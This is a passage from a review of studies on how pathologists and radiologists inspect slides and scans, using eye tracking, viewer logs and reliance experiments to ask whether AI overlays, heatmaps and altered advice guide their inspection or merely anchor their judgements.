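The pathologists rarely missed large tumours but missed more than half of the small ones. On one slide, with a tumour 0.27 mm across, the eye tracker recorded no fixation on the tumour by reader P8, who got the diagnosis wrong. In an overview of a slide 100,000 pixels wide, a tumour of that size would be less than 30 screen pixels across, smaller than the tracker's typical error for P8. The tracker could therefore have failed to register a glance at the tumour in the overview, but such a glance would hardly have been an inspection. The slide viewer's log is needed to tell whether P8 enlarged that part of the slide but looked elsewhere on the screen (a search error) or never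 enlarged it (a navigation error).

Extensive navigation did not guarantee a correct diagnosis either. Another reader went through 135 views of a slide with a 0.28 mm tumour, mostly at higher magnification, and still got it wrong.

Pathologists seem to miss cancer in lymph nodes mainly because they never look at the tumour. Thai, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sources of Error in Visual Search of Whole Slide Images*, classified the misses of ten pathologists in an experiment with the same design as the first one in PathoGaze1.0. Search errors made up 67.5% of the misses, recognition errors 11.7% and decision errors 20.4%. In Kundel and Nodine's study of lung nodules, search errors made up only about 30%. The figure for pathologists includes any tumours they never displayed at a useful magnification, a kind of miss that can't happen with a single chest film.

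Breast biopsies show the opposite pattern. Brunyé, Balla and colleagues (2023), in *From Image to Diagnosis*, tracked the eye movements of 90 trainee and fully qualified pathologists, who also had no AI. Experts had agreed beforehand which region of each slide was most important. The participants fixated that region in 94% of 1,075 readings but matched the experts' diagnosis in only 44%. Even if every reading without a fixation there was wrong, about 90% of the wrong diagnoses came after the participant had looked at the right region. A single 80-millisecond fixation counted, so some of these looks may have been very brief.

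A pathologist examining a lymph node may have to find a speck of cancer in a large area of normal tissue. In a breast biopsy, she usually finds the abnormal area but then has to choose among similar diagnoses. Brunyé and colleagues found that failing to describe the tissue's features correctly was the only factor strongly associated with a wrong diagnosis. Marking where to look could therefore help with many of the missed lymph node tumours but with few of the wrong breast diagnoses. An explanation that names a feature seems more promising for breast biopsies, though neither experiment tested one.

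### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tracked pathologists' gaze while they used an AI overlay. Thai and colleagues list 12 earlier studies that recorded gaze on digital slides, several of them to train AI models, but none examined how an AI display changed where pathologists looked. The closest study is by Kimeswenger and colleagues, who compared a network's map with pathologists' gaze. *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy towards AI-at-the-microscope* still describes measuring how AI assistance alters pathologists' search as a possible future use of viewing records.

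The evidence on pathologists and AI is therefore indirect. It comes from several kinds of record, each of which omits a different part of the inspection.

| Record | What researchers can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer log | Which tissue was on the screen, at what magnification and for how long | Where on the screen the pathologist looked |
| Gaze mapped onto the slide | Which of the displayed tissue the eyes landed on | Whether she recognised what was there |
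| Log of the AI controls | When she opened a mark or followed a recommendation | Whether she then examined the tissue |
| Decisions with and without AI | How far her answer moved towards the AI's | Whether she checked the tissue before moving |

A viewer log is more informative for a pathology slide than for an X-ray. If a pathologist never enlarged an area, she can't have examined its cells, and researchers can establish that without an eye tracker. The log is weaker evidence that she examined a particular cell, because the screen still shows many cells at high magnification.

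More navigation does not always mean better inspection. The residents in the 2025 lymph node experiment zoomed about twice as often as the more experienced pathologists. Longer viewing was associated with lower accuracy among residents but higher accuracy in the other groups. Residents may have spent longer on slides because they were unsure. If an AI display led pathologists to zoom less, researchers would need to know which tissue the pathologists had stopped enlarging before calling the change neglect.

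### Letting the AI steer

In *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2023) built and tested a slide viewer whose AI directly guided navigation to help pathologists find mitoses (dividing cells). The number of mitoses helps pathologists judge how aggressive a tumour is. A mitosis is about 0.01 mm across, and some tumours have fewer than 100 on a slide.

The researchers first watched six pathology professionals search for mitoses by hand. The professionals began with an overview, picked promising regions and then examined each one slowly at high magnification. NaviPath follows the same order. It recommends a broad area at low magnification, a smaller field within it at medium magnification, and individual cells that may be dividing at the highest magnification. Users can adjust how much weight the recommendations give to features such as cell density. After zooming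 in, they can use cues at the edge of the screen to jump to the next recommended place without panning across the tissue in between.

Fifteen pathology professionals then used the system. They saw more than twice as many mitoses in a given time as when they navigated by hand. Their precision (the share of the cells they identified as mitoses that really were) and recall (the share of all mitoses that they found) also rose. On average, their precision was about 22% higher than the AI achieved alone, and their recall was about 20% higher.

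Doing better than both the AI and unaided people meets Schemmer and colleagues' practical standard for appropriate reliance. If participants had accepted every AI recommendation, they should have done about as well as the AI. Instead, they seem to have rejected some of its false suggestions, which is better evidence of guided inspection than working faster would be.

The risk is that participants miss mitoses in the tissue they jump over. Gu and colleagues also found that participants navigated more consistently with NaviPath, and suggest that this can improve the quality of examinations. Consistency helps if everyone visits the right places, but they may also all skip the same ones. Average recall could rise even if participants missed more of the mitoses that the AI hadn't recommended. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to compare how often people found those mitoses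 with and without the system, and check in the viewer log whether the mitoses had been on screen.

### A circle in place of a heatmap

A heatmap causes a particular problem on a slide because pathologists use colour as evidence. The usual stains turn cell nuclei blue or purple and most of the surrounding material pink. A red or yellow layer changes those colours in the area that the AI marks as most important to examine.

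*High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* (Requa, Godard and colleagues, 2022) describes Mihm Diagnostic Assist, software from PathologyWatch that classifies skin samples. The software drew a simple circle around the suspicious region instead of a heatmap, to avoid covering the tissue, and kept the circle hidden until the pathologist opened it. It also gave its finding in words.

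The circle leaves the cells visible in their normal colours, and hiding it gives the pathologist a chance to look at the tissue first. Unlike a heatmap, the circle doesn't show which part of the region mattered most. When she zooms in far enough, the outline may be entirely off the screen. This would make it easier to look at the tissue without bias, but she would have no reminder of where the AI's region ended.

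Requa and colleagues, many of whom worked for the company, tested the software on 3,821 slides. It detected 98.9% of melanocytic lesions, the group that includes moles and melanomas, and 97.2% of basal cell carcinomas. These figures measure the algorithm's performance, not whether pathologists looked before they opened the circle or checked the tissue more carefully than they would have with a heatmap.

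### How far an AI's estimate moves a pathologist's

The most detailed evidence on reliance comes from a task that did not involve navigating a slide. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, small areas cut from larger slides. Laboratories need these percentages because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells, and one common method needs at least 25%. The first results from the experiment appeared in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024).

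The experts first made their estimates alone. Two weeks later they saw the same patches with the AI's estimate, coloured marks on the cells it had detected and example cells to explain its reasoning. The AI was a working model that detected cells very accurately on about half the patches and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts judged half of the patches with a ten-second countdown.

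With AI, estimates were closer to the true percentage on average, but when experts followed the AI's advice across the 25% line, the change was more often harmful than helpful. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (about 7%), an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of the line followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, correct advice moved a wrong first estimate to the correct side.

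The 7% is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start. The share must be higher among estimates where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the AI had been on the wrong side of the line for five patches, the 28 experts would have made 140 estimates with wrong advice. If they had been right alone in 112 of those, 38 changes would mean that they switched to the wrong answer in about a third, a relative self-reliance of 0.66.

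However, the AI may not have caused all 38 changes, because no group made both sets of estimates without it. Pathologists can also change their diagnoses without AI. In the lymph node recordings, eight pathologists happened to see the same slides again after a year and gave the same diagnosis in only 57 of 70 cases, although the second experiment offered fewer diagnoses to choose from, which may explain some of the changes.

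The count also leaves out cases in which the expert and the AI were both initially wrong. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) examines whether wrong AI output reinforces a pathologist's mistake in such cases.

### The anchoring model

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information that one has been shown, such as a number on a screen. To measure it, Rosbach and colleagues treated each AI-aided estimate as a mixture of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's:

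AI-aided estimate = constant + 0.55 × unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate + reader.

The last term allows for experts who generally estimate high or low. According to the model, if the AI's estimate for a patch had been ten points higher, the expert's would have been 4.4 points higher. So the experts gave the AI almost as much weight as their own earlier judgement.

Giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 doesn't in itself show a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that people should move about halfway towards well-meant advice that is independent of their own view, but that in practice they move only about 30% of the way. A weight of 0.44 is therefore close to the sensible amount if the AI is about as good as the expert. Anchoring is harmful when people can't give bad advice less weight. The experts gave the AI less weight when its estimate was further from the truth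 than their own first estimate, but they still moved towards it.

The model may also overstate the AI's influence. An expert's two estimates of a patch would differ somewhat even without AI. Since the AI's estimate contains information about the patch, it would help predict the expert's second estimate even if she had never seen the AI's. Some of the 0.44 probably reflects this.

### Ten seconds per patch

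The countdown increased the AI's weight.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the expert's unaided estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct first estimates overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

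Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure strains people's mental resources, so they rely on the AI. Relying on it could also be reasonable. Hurrying made the experts' own estimates worse but didn't affect the AI's, so the AI's deserved more weight. With AI, the countdown raised the average error by only half a point.

The researchers also conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but not more frequent, because the overturned estimates were further from the truth. That conclusion is based on 19 estimates in each condition, and the errors varied so much that a difference of eight points could easily be due to chance. A countdown for each image also differs from the pressure of a pathologist's working day, which comes mostly from the number of cases waiting.

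To compare individual experts, Rosbach and colleagues used a second measure:

reliance = distance moved from the first estimate / (distance moved + remaining distance to the AI's estimate).

An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. But the measure ignores direction, so if she had moved away from the AI, to 10%, she would still score 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25. Ordinary variation between the two rounds therefore counts as reliance.

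On this measure, more experienced experts relied on the AI less. The model predicts a score 0.18 lower for someone with more than 15 years' experience than for an equally confident person with under five. Experts also relied on the AI more when they felt more confident in their AI-aided answers.

The marks on individual cells let the experts check whether a cell that the AI had counted as tumour looked like a tumour cell. It is unknown whether they did, because the experiment ran in a web browser without eye tracking. As in the intensive care experiment, nobody saw the AI's advice without explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice.

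## Reliance experiments with heatmaps but no eye tracking

In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026), Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan gave radiologists AI advice both with and without an explanation, which the pathology experiment had not done. AuntMinnieEurope reports that radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when the advice came with a heatmap.

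### Mammograms with altered advice

Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms three times, first without AI, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The sessions were at least a month apart. The AI graded each mammogram on a scale like BI-RADS, which radiologists use to rate findings from negative to highly suggestive of cancer. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

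In a study by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists saw the AI's advice before deciding on some mammograms and only after deciding on others. The researchers counted it as automation bias when a radiologist followed wrong advice shown first, and as anchoring bias when a radiologist gave up a correct first answer for wrong advice shown afterwards.

| Wrong advice followed | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
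|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Advice shown second | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Without heatmaps, the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong advice shown first and 38.3% of the wrong advice shown second. The two most experienced followed 30.0% and 28.3%. With heatmaps, the least experienced pair followed 20.0% of the wrong advice shown first, while the most experienced pair still made a biased decision in about one in six cases. Each percentage comes from about 60 readings by two people, so the gap between 41.7% and 30.0% is only seven readings.

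The radiologists in this experiment followed wrong AI advice almost as often when they had already answered as when they saw the advice first. Answering first therefore gave them little protection. Pesapane, writing in AuntMinnieEurope, advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and calls this the easiest available protection against anchoring. The count for advice shown second is stricter because it includes only cases in which the first answer was right, whereas the count for advice shown first probably includes some mammograms that the radiologist would have misjudged alone. However, the radiologists had already read every mammogram unaided in the first session, so neither order tested what happens when AI advice comes before any look at the image.

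The counts also give all shifts equal weight, even though a shift from "probably benign" to "suspicious" can send a patient for a biopsy and one from "negative" to "benign" makes little difference to her. A shift could even have corrected an AI recommendation that was off by one category.

### Whether the heatmap gave the error away

It isn't clear whether the researchers changed the heatmaps to match the altered advice. Suppose the AI correctly rated a mass as suspicious and its heatmap highlighted the mass. If the researchers lowered the rating but kept the heatmap, a radiologist would see the mass highlighted next to advice that it was probably benign, and the mismatch could prompt her to reject the advice.

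Real AI errors would seldom come with such a clue. When an AI misses a cancer, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may highlight something else or nothing in particular. Unaltered heatmaps could therefore help radiologists catch errors that experimenters introduced without helping them catch the AI's own errors.

An unaltered heatmap wouldn't reveal every shift, though. Grad-CAM shows location but not grade, so the heatmap for a "probably benign" mass may look much like the one for a "suspicious" mass. If most shifts were between categories with similar heatmaps, mismatches alone would not explain why radiologists followed wrong advice only half as often.

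Researchers could instead compute a new heatmap for the altered category, since Grad-CAM can explain any of a network's scores. But the network would not have chosen that category, so the heatmap would still differ from one that accompanied a real error. Taib and colleagues avoided this problem by using the AI's own mistakes. This approach requires many images, because if an AI is wrong on 5% of mammograms, researchers would need about 1,200 to find 60 errors.

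### The order of sessions and the number of readers

All the radiologists used the heatmaps last, after a whole session with an AI that gave altered advice on 30% of mammograms. They had not been told about the alterations, but any who noticed the errors would have trusted the AI less in the next session, with or without heatmaps.

Earlier experience with an AI may strongly affect how much clinicians rely on it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with simulated AI advice but no heatmaps. The first ten recommendations were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The error rate after the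 first ten was 30%, as in the Milan experiment, but these radiologists seem to have been more easily misled. The initial run of correct advice could be one reason, though the two experiments also differed in their images and in how they counted errors.

If the Milan radiologists had become more suspicious of the AI in general, they should have rejected more of its correct advice too. On the unaltered mammograms, their accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, so they still seem to have benefited from the AI. But detecting a general loss of trust would require comparing the heatmap session with the session that had AI advice without heatmaps.

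Even a small loss of trust in correct advice could cancel the benefit of heatmaps in practice. With heatmaps, radiologists followed about 18 fewer of every 100 wrong recommendations shown first. That prevents 5.5 errors per 100 mammograms if 30% of recommendations are wrong, but only about 0.9 if 5% are wrong. Radiologists would lose that smaller gain if they replaced one more of every 100 correct recommendations with a wrong answer.

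The published statistics are also hard to reconcile with the counts. Radiologists followed wrong advice shown first in 65 of 180 readings without heatmaps and 32 of 180 with them, an odds ratio of 0.38 for heatmaps versus no heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers' model gave an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.71. That is closer to 1, although adjusting for differences between readers and cases normally moves an odds ratio away from 1. The interval is also narrower than the range of roughly 0.24 to 0.62 that 360 independent readings would give. The model may have included other readings or defined the outcome differently.

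If all six radiologists followed wrong advice less often with heatmaps, a test that counted each radiologist once would give P = .03, compared with the published P < .001. Both results favour heatmaps, but six radiologists are too few to represent the profession. The researchers present the experiment as a demonstration that biased decisions can be reduced, not as an estimate of how common they are in screening.

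*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022) controlled better for practice. Its four radiologists classified 200 images of suspicious breast lesions without AI, then again six weeks later, before using the AI. The difference between the first two rounds shows how much their answers changed without any help. Repeating the session with plain AI advice in Milan would similarly have shown how much of the improvement came from a further session.

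### Sonographers with example images and heatmaps

Clinicians may find an explanation less useful when it comes from the same model that made the error. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested this with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. The participants estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads, first without the model's help, then with its estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation, waiting at least 24 hours between stages.

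The model compared parts of the new image with parts of images from its training, called prototypes. It weighted the similarities to choose one of 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks wide. The explanation showed the prototypes that contributed most, with boxes and heatmaps marking the matching regions. On average, four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning. This comparison was part of the model's calculation, unlike a Grad-CAM heatmap.

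The participants' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 with the model's estimate, and 14.3 when they also saw explanations. The further drop with explanations was not statistically significant. The changes for individual participants imply a 95% confidence interval for that effect from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7, so the explanations could have been usefully beneficial or slightly harmful.

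Six participants became more accurate with explanations and four less accurate. The following four responded in very different ways.

| Participant | Agreement with model, without explanations | Agreement with model, with explanations | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 98% | 7.1 days smaller |
| 1 | 29% | 37% | 7.1 days smaller |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 days larger |
| 8 | 97% | 69% | 4.4 days larger |

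Participant 0 reported that seeing where the model looked improved trust and understanding. This participant then agreed with almost every estimate. That was bound to help, because the model's average error was only 9.4 days. Participant 8 lost interest in the model because of the explanations and stopped revealing its estimates. Participant 6 thought proof of the model's accuracy was enough of an explanation.

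Participant 1 is the most likely to have used the explanations to guide their inspection. Their error fell as much as participant 0's, although their agreement with the model rose only slightly. They wrote that the model had predicted where to look, but was sometimes "completely off". But practice could have caused the improvement, since everyone saw the explanations last and no stage repeated the model's estimates without them.

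Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether participants relied on the model when they should have. They counted reliance as appropriate if a participant moved towards the model's estimate when it was more accurate than their own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was less accurate. By this measure, reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of decisions without explanations and 69.2% with them, not a significant difference. The measure counts a move of any size, so a participant who changed their estimate by a single day towards a much better one would receive the same credit as a participant who adopted it.

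Participants who said the explanations had helped tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74). In the intensive care experiment, by contrast, physicians' ratings of explanations did not match how often they looked at them. The Oxford researchers also recorded characteristics such as age and experience beforehand, but none predicted who would benefit. With ten participants, they could have detected only a strong relationship.

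The task may have made the explanations unusually hard to use. Sonographers normally measure the fetal head instead of judging the fetus's age by eye, and none of the participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before. One participant found that the boxes and heatmaps "often bore no relationship to the test image". The experiment also used still images. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, notes that no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI advice during live scanning.

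### Boxes and example images on chest X-rays

Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave physicians explanations that supported the AI's advice even when the advice was wrong. In 2022, they had 220 American physicians each diagnose eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Two of the eight recommendations were wrong.

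The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation, either a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice or a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, shown beside the patient's. Three radiologists, rather than a model, prepared both kinds, so the explanations could not expose an error by accident.

| | Boxes | Example X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with right advice | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
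| Correct diagnoses with wrong advice | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes helped physicians more than examples did when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians usually gave the wrong diagnosis with either explanation. The difference in accuracy between the two, 2.5 percentage points, is too uncertain to show which was safer. The data are compatible with boxes making physicians anywhere from about 11 points less accurate to about six points more accurate than examples did.

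These results look much worse than those in Milan, but the tasks differed. Here the physicians had to name a diagnosis, and some of the X-rays were hard. Only 45 of 70 physicians identified a rib fracture even when the AI correctly named it and drew a box around it. Nobody made the final diagnosis without AI advice, so it's impossible to tell how many errors the advice caused.

Prinster and colleagues concluded that boxes increased "simple trust", which they also described as reliance without verification. They measured it by how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice or departed from it. A physician who agreed after 10 seconds would score higher than one who agreed after 20. But a box takes less time to read than a second X-ray, so the higher score could mean that physicians checked less, or that they checked just as carefully and had less to look at. The researchers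 could have used an eye tracker to separate time spent on the patient's X-ray from time spent reading the explanation.

The experiment also had no group that received advice without an explanation. Susanne Gaube and colleagues had compared X-ray advice with and without annotations, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that the annotations significantly helped physicians who were not radiologists, while radiologists improved only slightly. However, that comparison covered only correct advice. The Oxford study later tested example images and included a model's real errors. It too found no clear improvement in appropriate reliance, but it did not compare the examples with boxes.

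### What gaze recordings would add

A radiologist could reject wrong advice because she inspected the tissue or because the heatmap looked odd. Suppose one radiologist always judges the tissue correctly herself, while another decides only by whether the heatmap seems to fit the advice. The next table shows what each would do.

| | Heatmap seems to fit the advice | Heatmap looks odd |
|---|---|---|
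| **Advice right** | Both accept | The first accepts, the second rejects |
| **Advice wrong** | The first rejects, the second accepts | Both reject |

If the Milan researchers had left the heatmaps unaltered, most of the correct advice would have had a fitting heatmap, and some of the wrong advice would have had an odd one. The two radiologists would make the same decisions in those cases, even though only one had inspected the mammogram. Outside the experiment, the radiologist who hadn't inspected it would accept a wrong diagnosis whenever its heatmap looked convincing.

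There is some evidence that radiologists judge an AI by how its heatmap looks. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, their trust depended mainly on how certain the AI was and whether the heatmap looked plausible. A radiologist might judge a heatmap implausible after studying the tissue under it, or at a glance because the red patch lies outside the breast. Despite his favourable results, Pesapane warns in AuntMinnieEurope that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing and should serve only as a prompt to look again.

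Eye tracking could help distinguish the two responses in an experiment like the one in Milan. A radiologist who inspected the tissue would usually look at it for some time before rejecting the advice, whereas one who distrusted the heatmap might reject the advice after a brief look. If the advice were shown second, researchers could measure whether the radiologist looked at the tissue again after the advice appeared. As with any overlay, they would need a way to switch off the heatmap.

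Readers' own accounts only partly explain why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents who changed a rating after seeing the AI's output cited either a finding they had overlooked or trust in the AI. The first reason suggests that the AI guided their inspection, and the second that they deferred to it. But a resident who trusted the AI might also have looked again, and might not remember how carefully. RSNA reported that Dratsch and colleagues planned to use eye tracking to learn more about how radiologists make decisions with AI.

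Gaze data would also help explain why radiologists still accepted some wrong advice when they had heatmaps. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have misread the heatmap, given too much weight to the AI's apparent confidence, or relied on mental shortcuts under time pressure. As with the false boxes in the Japanese experiment, the right training would depend on whether the radiologists had examined the tissue closely.
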